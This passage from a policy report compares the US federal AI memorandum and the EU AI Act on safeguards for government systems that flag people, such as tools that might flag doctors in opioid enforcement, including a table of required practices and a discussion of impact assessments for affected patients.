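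Other agencies complied more easily by reclassifying their uses. The Energy Department changed two uses from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the required practices. Both were general office assistants, so the change may well have been correct, but a police agency could reclassify a system that ranks suspects in the same way.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on overseeing systems that flag people, though it doesn't apply to American opioid enforcement. It bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It classifies other tools that help police assess a person's risk of offending as "high-risk" and places duties on both the companies that make them and the authorities that use them.

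Those duties aren't in force yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them for law enforcement and similar uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Once the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems apply, an authority must assign oversight of such a system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Public bodies must assess beforehand which groups the system could harm, and must suspend it if it turns out to be dangerous. People subject to certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's part in them. Authorities must normally tell people when they use such a system on them, but police follow a separate directive, according to *Deployer obligations*, a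 guide from the Austrian regulator RTR. That directive lets countries delay or withhold the information to protect an investigation.

The Act closes one gap that the American memorandum leaves open. A system that only does preparatory work can sometimes avoid the high-risk label, but the European Commission says that a system that profiles people cannot, and gives the example of a tool that scores the danger to victims of domestic violence. A score that ranked named doctors by their likelihood of offending would presumably count as profiling too. But like the memorandum, the Act excludes systems that only apply rules written by people.

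| Safeguard | US memorandum | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Not required | Not required |
| Published count of wrong flags | Monitoring required, publication not | Monitoring required, publication not |
| Harm to third parties, with a stopping level | Impact assessment; agency must stop if it can't reduce the risk; no set level | Assessment of affected groups; suspension if dangerous; no set level |
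| Specialist review and right to contest | Trained overseers; appeal "when appropriate" | Competent overseers; explanation of some decisions, with exceptions for police |
| Plan for patients | Not required | Not required |

A conscientious official could use the impact assessment to protect patients. Under the memorandum, the assessment should cover the likely effects on the public and planned measures to reduce them, so for a system that flags doctors, it could describe what happens to a practice's patients after a suspension and who will treat them. But an agency could also comply by assessing only the effect on the doctors, since the memorandum doesn't mention people who lose a service because the government acted against its provider.
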